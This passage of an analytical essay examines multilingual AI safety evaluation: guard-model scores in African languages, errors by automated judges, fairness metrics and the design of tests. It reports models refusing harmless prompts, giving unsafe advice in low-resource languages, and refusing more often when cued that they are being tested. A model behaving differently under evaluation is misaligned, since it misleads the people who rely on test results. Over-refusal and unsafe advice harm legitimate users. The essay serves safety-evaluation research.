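Kappa between the judge and the human annotators was 0.69 in Hindi, 0.61 in Odia, 0.60 in Punjabi and 0.57 in Nepali. If both used the four labels in the overall proportions, they would agree on about 34% of answers by chance. A kappa of 0.69 would then mean agreement on about 80% of answers, and 0.57 on about 72%. The annotators agreed with one another only slightly better than the judge agreed with them (0.67 against an average of about 0.64), so some of the disagreement comes from answers that are hard for anyone to classify.

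In a separate sample of 400 answers, GPT-4o labelled 33 harmful answers as safe and 15 harmless ones as unsafe. The paper reports the 33 misses as 8.25% of all answers, which understates how often the judge missed harmful ones. If GPT-4o labelled about 75 of the 400 answers unsafe, in line with the full results, about 60 of those labels were correct, and it would have missed 33 of about 93 harmful answers, or roughly a third. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri say that the misses occurred in lower-resource languages, but without counts for each language, nobody can correct the published rates.

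Guard models are trained to classify requests or answers as safe or unsafe, and some developers use them to filter chatbots and score tests. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested such models in ten African languages. It started with questions that 155 doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries had written for an earlier project. GPT-5 used each question to write five to eight rules for how a chatbot should respond in that setting. Two other models then wrote one conversation that followed the rules and another that broke them, and Google Translate put the rules and conversations into the local languages.

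The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of violations a model detects with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

| Guard model | All in English | Local conversation, English rules | All in the local language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
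| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Every guard model in the table except PolyGuard did worse in the African languages than in English. NeMoGuard's score of 1.4 suggests that it caught almost no violations, so a tester who used it as a judge would find almost no harm. OpenAI's published multilingual results for its two gpt-oss-safeguard models cover only general knowledge. The scores in the table are more relevant, and they show that the larger model isn't always the better judge.

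Translation errors explain some of the drop. Abdullahi and colleagues removed items whose translations got low automatic quality scores, which cut the Igbo test set from 388 items to 98 and the Nyanja set from 144 to 39. They dropped Tumbuka, a language of southern Africa, because its translations scored close to zero. The filter makes the remaining results more trustworthy, but it leaves no safety result for Tumbuka, the language the translation software handled worst. Native speakers checked only 20 items in each of four languages.

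*AfriGuard* gives further evidence that automated judges are weak. Across the African languages it tested, nearly half of the guard models scored 53.1 or lower at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, close to what guessing would score if half the requests were harmful. Azime and colleagues also trained a refusal detector and report that it performed 43.9% better on average than existing ones, so earlier counts of refusals in these languages may contain many errors.

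Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, compared five moderation systems with native speakers in eleven languages. The systems were less accurate than an individual speaker in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. The researchers also found that the language a system reads worst can look the most fairly treated when judged by false alarms alone, because a system that recognises nothing in a language raises no false alarms in it. Similarly, a model that can't answer gives no harmful answers. Two of the three authors work for a company, Tuteliq, but outsiders can check the five systems and the test sets.

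### Failed answers to people with legitimate questions

All these tests mainly measure whether a chatbot gives harmful help to people who ask for it. But most chatbot users have no harmful purpose, and a mistaken answer can hurt them directly.

In one example from the joint test, a prompt asked how to deal with a neighbour who was making unlicensed firearms. In English, the model advised avoiding contact and reporting the neighbour to the authorities, but in Farsi it recommended talking to the neighbour directly, which could put the user in danger. The human reviewer rejected the Farsi answer, but the automated judge accepted it. Another prompt, in Swahili, asked what to do after someone had hacked an online tax account, and the model explained how to view the account's transactions. These are single cases, so they don't show how often such answers occur.

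An answer can also be useless because it is in the wrong language. One of the two models answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. An English refusal that includes good advice counts as safe, but it doesn't help someone who reads only Telugu. One model answered Cantonese prompts entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin 42% of the time.

This matters most for health questions and personal crises. *AlbanianLLMSafety* has 354 prompts on health and 395 on self-harm, which together make up a quarter of the set. Many are written from the point of view of a young or vulnerable person rather than someone planning a crime. Zaghouani and colleagues suggest labelling an answer safe if it refuses or redirects the person appropriately, and unsafe if it contains harmful content. A garbled reply to a teenager who mentions suicide fits neither label. A judge that has to choose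 one will probably choose "safe", because the reply contains nothing harmful.

The earlier example of languages A and B shows how much a misuse test could miss. Suppose people ask a chatbot 10,000 questions in each language, including 100 harmful requests and 200 urgent health questions. The harmful-output rate is 10% in both languages, so the model gives 10 harmful answers in each. If it handles health questions as well as it handles other requests, it gives usable answers to all 200 in language A but only 40 in language B. A misuse test would rate the two languages equally safe, even though 160 urgent health questions in language B didn't get a usable answer.

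Pattnayak and Chowdhuri avoid part of this problem by counting factually wrong answers as unsafe, whether or not the prompt was harmful. Dangerous medical advice then lowers a language's score even in reply to an innocent question. But the same label covers hate speech and instructions for violence, so a high unsafe rate doesn't show whether a model is too willing to help with harm or too poor at the language to give correct advice.

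## What an equitable safety evaluation would have to measure

A claim that a model is equally safe in English and Igbo could mean that it gives harmful answers to the same share of harmful requests in both languages. It could also mean that the model refuses the same share of the harmful requests it understands, has the same refusal selectivity, or is equally useful to people with legitimate questions. A weaker claim is that the model meets a minimum standard in every language. A model can meet one of these standards and fail the others.

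### Standards of equality and their conflicts

The table uses languages A and B from the earlier example and adds two more invented languages, C and D. In language C, the model understands half of all requests, refuses 90% of the harmful ones it understands, and produces something usable in 60% of its attempts to answer. In language D, it understands every request and refuses all the harmful ones, but also refuses 10% of the harmless ones. In the other rows, it never refuses a harmless request.

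| Language | Harmful-output rate, all harmful requests | Refusal of understood harmful requests | Refusal selectivity | Usable answers to harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 90 points | 100% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 20 points | 20% |
| B after the model learns it fully | 50% | 50% | 50 points | 100% |
| C | 3% | 90% | 45 points | 30% |
| D | 0% | 100% | 90 points | 90% |

Each of the other languages matches language A in exactly one column, so a developer who could choose which column to publish could call any of them equal to A.

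A minimum standard gives yet another result. If the standard requires a model to refuse at least 85% of the harmful requests it understands and to give usable answers to at least 80% of harmless ones, only A and D pass, even though their figures differ.

A model that understands one language better than another can't meet all of these standards at once. In language C, it refuses 45 of every 100 harmful requests. To match the 90 refusals in language A, it would also have to refuse 45 of the 50 it misunderstands. Because it can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones when it misunderstands them, it would presumably refuse 45 of every 100 harmless requests too. The extra refusals would leave its selectivity at 45 points (90 − 45).

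### Error rates across groups

Researchers have faced similar conflicts in software that makes decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. One common standard, demographic parity, requires approving the same share of applicants from each group. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) repeat an earlier objection that a lender could meet this standard by picking reliable borrowers in one group and unreliable ones in the other, as long as the percentages matched. They add that this can happen without ill intent when there is little training data about the second group. Equal harmful-output rates can hide the same kind of difference if a model carefully refuses harmful requests in English but gives confused answers to them in Igbo.

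Hardt and colleagues propose a stricter standard, equalized odds. For refusals, let *Y* be 1 if a request is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and let *R* be 1 if the model refuses it. Equalized odds then requires

P(*R* = 1 | English, *Y* = *y*) = P(*R* = 1 | Igbo, *Y* = *y*), for both *y* = 0 and *y* = 1

Equalized odds requires the refusal rates for harmful requests and for harmless requests to each be the same across languages. Equal selectivity is a weaker condition because it requires only the difference between those two rates to be the same. Languages A and D have equal selectivity but don't satisfy equalized odds.

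A single rate can hide large differences in selectivity, as a worked example in *Fairness Metrics* (2020) shows. A classifier correctly flags 70% of one group and 40% of another, and wrongly flags 20% and 40%. If these were refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests in two languages, selectivity would be 50 points in the first language and zero in the second, where the model would refuse harmless requests as often as harmful ones.

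Even equalized odds can't guarantee a good model. Hardt and colleagues point out that a rule that gives everyone the same decision always satisfies it. A chatbot that refused every request in every language would therefore satisfy it too. They also prove that a test using only the decisions, the true outcomes and the groups can't always distinguish a fair process from an unfair one. Similarly, refusal counts alone may not show whether a chatbot understood the requests it refused.

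### The levelling-down objection

A gap between groups can also be closed by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other group, which *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls "levelling down". In its hypothetical example, a screening tool misses more cancers in Black patients than in white patients. The developers can flag more Black patients as high-risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Once the false alarms become unacceptable, the developers can still close the remaining gap by making the tool miss more cancers in white patients, but this doesn't help any Black patients.

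The philosopher Nils Holtug, whom they quote, traces the objection to the idea that one outcome can't be better than another if it is better for nobody. Someone who values equality for its own sake can reject that idea. But people who want equal AI safety for Igbo speakers presumably want Igbo speakers to be better off.

The objection to levelling down still applies to language B, although this isn't strictly levelling down because nobody has made the English service worse. The equal harmful-output rate comes from failed answers, which make the chatbot worse for speakers of B. A developer could even cut the rate to zero by blocking the language. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a similar response to a court order in Jackson, Mississippi, where the city closed its public swimming pools rather than desegregate them.

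*Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* reports an experiment that came close to levelling down. It tested 20 guard models on standard American English and 50 other English dialects. Their average accuracy was 82.8% in standard English and 67.1% in the dialects. Adding eight worked examples to the prompt cut the gap from 15.7 points to 1.8, but accuracy in standard English fell to 67.7%, which implies about 65.9% in the dialects. The gap narrowed because accuracy fell by about 15 points in standard English and only about 1 point in the dialects.

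The objection doesn't apply to reducing harmful help. If a developer cuts the harmful-output rate in English from 10% to 5% while the rate in Igbo stays at 10%, the gap grows but no Igbo speaker is worse off. The objection also doesn't apply to delaying an improvement to a model's Igbo until the model can refuse dangerous requests, because the delay protects potential victims.

Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend setting minimum rates for every group instead of requiring equal rates. They also want developers to publish each group's results, since reporting only the gap between groups can hide that one group became worse off. For chatbots, a limit on harmful answers isn't enough, because a developer can meet it by blocking a language. There also have to be minimum rates for refusing harmful requests that the chatbot understood and for giving usable answers to harmless ones.

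### Choosing languages and requests

Testers should choose languages by how many people use the model in them and how much damage a failure could do. They should also consider how many people speak each language, because user counts may leave out people who gave up on a chatbot that handles their language badly. The Frontier Model Forum recommends weighing speaker numbers against the variety of scripts and language families, local threats, and the chance that attackers will seek out a poorly protected language.

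An evaluation needs both translated and locally written requests in each language. Translated requests allow a comparison with English, but Lemofouet and colleagues conclude from their review that translated English tests don't adequately cover harms rooted in local culture. Testers can translate the local requests into English to see whether the model misses a local harm in English too or only in the local language. They should report results for the two sets separately, since a higher harmful-output rate on local requests could come from harder subjects rather than weaker protection.

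Speakers of each language should check whether each translation still makes the same harmful request, not only whether it is grammatical. They should do this before anyone sees the model's answers, so that the results can't influence which translations they reject. If they reject a translation, the testers should remove both it and its English counterpart from the comparison.

Every harmful request also needs a harmless counterpart with similar wording and length. Without one, a tester can't calculate selectivity or tell how often the model fails at ordinary tasks. Over-refusal isn't always worse outside English. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found very high over-refusal rates in some South Asian languages, but *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili.

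### Probing comprehension and sorting every answer

In a separate conversation, the tester should ask the model to summarise each request without carrying it out. The model should be allowed to reply in English or the test language, because it may understand a request but write the language poorly. A speaker of the test language then compares each summary with the request. If the model fails to summarise harmful requests, repeating the task with harmless ones shows whether it has a problem with the language or is avoiding the subject.

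The refusal rate on understood requests needs careful interpretation, because the requests a model understands in Igbo may be the shortest or most obviously dangerous ones. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* when an automated check rejected some of their partly translated requests. The number of rejections varied with which parts were translated and into what language, and leaving out every request with a rejected version changed the mix of harms tested. A tester using a comprehension probe can reduce the problem by checking how the model answered the same requests in English, as Nawal and colleagues did.

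The tester then sorts every answer to a harmful request into one of four categories: harmful, refusal, language deflection or failed answer. For harmless requests, the "harmful" category is replaced by "usable". *TukaBench* supports reporting the rates of harmful and off-target answers together, because either rate can mislead by itself.

Speakers of the language should check a random sample of the automated judge's labels in each category. In an audit of 185 answers, Zhou and colleagues found that two automated judges agreed with people more often about refusals than about harmful compliance. The harmful label, which matters most for the reported harmful-output rate, may therefore need the most checking.

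If the sample is large enough, testers can correct the published rate for the judge's mistakes. Let *d* be the share of truly harmful answers that the judge detects and *f* the share of other answers that it wrongly calls harmful. Then

true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Suppose the judge labels 12% of answers harmful in both English and Igbo, and wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers in each. If it detects 95% of harmful answers in English, the true rate is about 11%, or (12 − 2)/(95 − 2). If it detects only 70% in Igbo, the true rate there is about 15%, or (12 − 2)/(70 − 2). The measured rates are equal only because the judge misses a larger share of harmful answers in Igbo.

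The test should also look like ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) gave four models either an explicit cue that they were being tested or a cue that they were in ordinary use. The test cue raised refusals of harmful prompts by an average of 14.4 points in Indic languages and 10.6 points in English. An obvious test can therefore make a model look safer than it is, by an amount that differs between languages.

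### How many requests a test needs

Poor comprehension makes a test less precise, because only the requests a model understands show how well it refuses. For a refusal rate *p* measured on *n* requests, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 300 requests and a rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 6 points either way. If the model understands only 30% of the requests, *n* falls to 90 and the margin grows to about 10 points. The tester would need 1,000 requests to get back to 6 points. The small models in the test by Nawal and colleagues understood one request in ten in Igbo, and at that rate the tester would need 3,000.

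Many tests fall far short of this. Faruna used 14 requests per language, which gives a margin of error of about 26 percentage points at a refusal rate of 50%, even if the model understood every request.

Sending each request several times helps when a model answers inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues found that models answered less consistently in low-resource languages. They chose ten attempts per request after a simulation in which the underlying pattern of safety explained 24% of the variation with one attempt and 73% with ten. But ten answers to each of 90 requests still cover only 90 situations, not 900.

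When an evaluation sets a minimum standard for the worst-served language, chance alone can make one language look worse than the others. Suppose a model's true refusal rate is 90% in each of 20 languages, and testers measure it with 90 understood requests per language. The lowest of the 20 measured rates would typically be about 84%. Testers should therefore retest the lowest-scoring languages with new requests before concluding that the model protects those speakers less well.

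### A results table for one language

The next table shows invented results for a language L, with English for comparison. The test had 300 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one, and speakers of each language confirmed every label. Each percentage is out of all 300 requests of that kind unless the row is labeled otherwise.

| Measure | English | Language L |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests understood | 100% | 30% |
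| Harmful answers | 12% | 12% |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 86% | 20% |
| Language deflections on harmful requests | 0% | 10% |
| Failed answers to harmful requests | 2% | 58% |
| Refusal of understood harmful requests | 86% (±4 points) | 50% (±10 points) |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 5% | 8% |
| Refusal selectivity | 81 points | 12 points |
| Usable answers to harmless requests | 92% | 22% |

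The headline harmful-output rate is 12% in both English and L. But the model refuses only half of the harmful requests it understands in L, which is 36 percentage points lower than in English and a much larger difference than the margins of error. It also gives usable answers to fewer than a quarter of harmless requests in L, which would fall below any reasonable minimum standard for usefulness, whatever the harmful-output rate.

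The full counts also allow a rough forecast of the harmful-output rate if the model's comprehension improves. Suppose that of the 90 requests the model understood, it refused 45, gave harmful answers to 27, and tried but failed to answer 18. If a new version understood all 300 requests and responded in the same proportions, its harmful-output rate would be 30%. If its failed attempts also succeeded, the rate would be 50%.

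Testers need to repeat the evaluation when the model's command of a language improves. They could run the comprehension probe, which takes little effort, on every new version and repeat the full test whenever comprehension has risen noticeably.

### What the Frontier Model Forum and the "dual curse" paper propose

The Frontier Model Forum's brief of July 2026 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It recommends much of the same procedure, including tests written by native speakers and separate validation of automated judges for each language. It also recommends that developers report results by language, dialect, type of harm and disagreement between raters instead of combining them in one score, and that they test the model and the finished product separately, since a failure might come from the model or from the filters around it.

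The brief doesn't recommend a comprehension probe, a count of failed answers or a set of harmless requests. Those omissions are understandable in a document about attackers, but a developer who followed it closely could still mistake a model's limited ability for good safeguards. The brief is also guidance from an industry body and doesn't require members to publish anything.

*Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, focuses more on ordinary speakers, who face a "dual curse" of more harmful content and less relevant help. Only 18 of the 207 studies it reviewed meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages. It proposes that developers publish, for each language, the share of adversarial prompts that produce forbidden content and the share of legitimate requests that the model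 refuses. Local communities would decide what counts as legitimate. Developers would also publish the gap between English and each language, and the largest gap of all.

These two headline figures would not capture one of the two curses, less relevant help. Languages A and B would get identical scores on both, even though speakers of B get far fewer usable answers. The paper's evidence for this curse comes mainly from failed answers, which are neither attacks nor refusals. Adding the share of usable answers would capture the difference.

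The paper also argues that developers must build safety into pretraining, because later training can't make up for what the model never learned about a language. Its main evidence is work by Shen and colleagues, in which the gap between languages appeared only after safety training and the scoring model did no better than chance in low-resource languages. To its credit, the paper lists findings that would count against this explanation, including a scoring model trained only on high-resource languages that works just as well in low-resource ones, and evidence that better tokenization alone closes the gap.

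But the evidence for earlier intervention is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The paper acknowledges that its key figures come mostly from Shen and colleagues and need replication. Its opening claim about GPT-5 in Javanese cites their 2024 paper, which tested GPT-4 and predates GPT-5. It cites another study for the claim that earlier safety training reduces harm by 78% to 89%, and doesn't test the method itself.

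Its experiment with English dialects also provides some evidence against the need for earlier intervention. Fine-tuning the guard models on dialect examples raised accuracy to 97.4% and cut the average gap to 0.2 points or less, without any new pretraining. The models still missed harmful text from six dialect communities more often, by 5.6 to 6.4 points, and the paper cites this as support for its argument. But the results could equally show that later training solves most of the problem when a model already knows the language well. That would fit the earlier self-distillation results, where Llama learned to refuse in Swahili while Qwen could often recognise harm but not write a valid answer. Earlier intervention seems most necessary where models understand the language poorly, which is another reason to measure comprehension.

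### Cost, annotators and exposure to harmful text

A full evaluation in every language is impractical. If two speakers each spend two minutes on each of 600 answers, labelling takes 40 hours per language. That comes to 1,000 hours for 25 languages, which a large developer can easily manage, but 280,000 hours for 7,000 languages. These totals exclude the time needed to write and check the requests.

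Schlaepfer (2026), in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap*, calls investment in thousands of languages "hardly practical" and suggests agreeing on criteria for where to start, such as the greatest benefit for the most people. Applying that criterion strictly would always put small languages last. The Frontier Model Forum suggests tiers, with full coverage for priority languages, basic coverage for others, and a minimum safety level plus targeted research for low-resource languages. The "dual curse" paper recommends 20 to 25 languages, with at least two from each of six resource levels.

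For the remaining languages, a developer could check the model's comprehension using only harmless requests, to identify languages in which it has become capable enough to need a full test. The developer should list the others as untested, so that nobody mistakes the lack of a bad result for evidence of safety. Schlaepfer likewise wants developers to state which languages their products cover and to include language-specific checks in their pre-release tests.

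Finding people to do the work can be harder than paying them. For dangerous technical subjects, the Forum wants evaluators with both native fluency and specialist knowledge, but few speakers of a small language will also be experts in, say, virology. A speaker could work with a specialist, but the specialist would then depend on the speaker's translation of the details. With only one or two qualified people, the results also depend heavily on their personal judgment, so testers should publish how often the evaluators disagreed.

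Testing a language with few speakers may repeatedly require the same small community to read a great deal of violent, abusive or sexual text, whereas a company can spread this work over many annotators in a widely spoken language. The proposed test limits this reading because half of its requests are harmless, and automated tools can remove obvious refusals before anyone reads them, although testers would still need to check a sample for errors. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* adds that communities should be able to refuse to take part, or allow research but not commercial use of their data. If a community refuses, its language may remain untested, and developers shouldn't assume that a model is safe in that language.

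### Severe misuse and everyday harm

For severe misuse, the right standard is the highest rate of dangerous answers in any language the model can handle, not equality between speakers. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can translate the request into whichever language works best, and the potential victims may live anywhere.

For the most severe harms, the acceptable rate of harmful answers is much lower and therefore harder to demonstrate. If a model gives no harmful answers to 300 requests, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1%. If the model understood only 90 of those requests, the upper limit for requests it understands is about 3%. A rate that high might be acceptable for insults or petty fraud, but not for instructions that could kill thousands of people.

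For these dangers, the Frontier Model Forum wants testers to measure uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what a person could do without it, as well as whether the model follows its rules. It proposes comparing the model with a web search in the same language. A correct answer might add more in a language with little technical material online. But an attacker with translation software can also search the English web, so testers should compare the model with a translated English search too.

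Uplift is a poor measure of everyday harm. The Farsi answer that recommended talking to a gun-making neighbour gave no help to a criminal, so a test of uplift would have missed the problem. Even models that pass every test for severe misuse therefore need to meet a separate minimum standard for everyday safety in each language.
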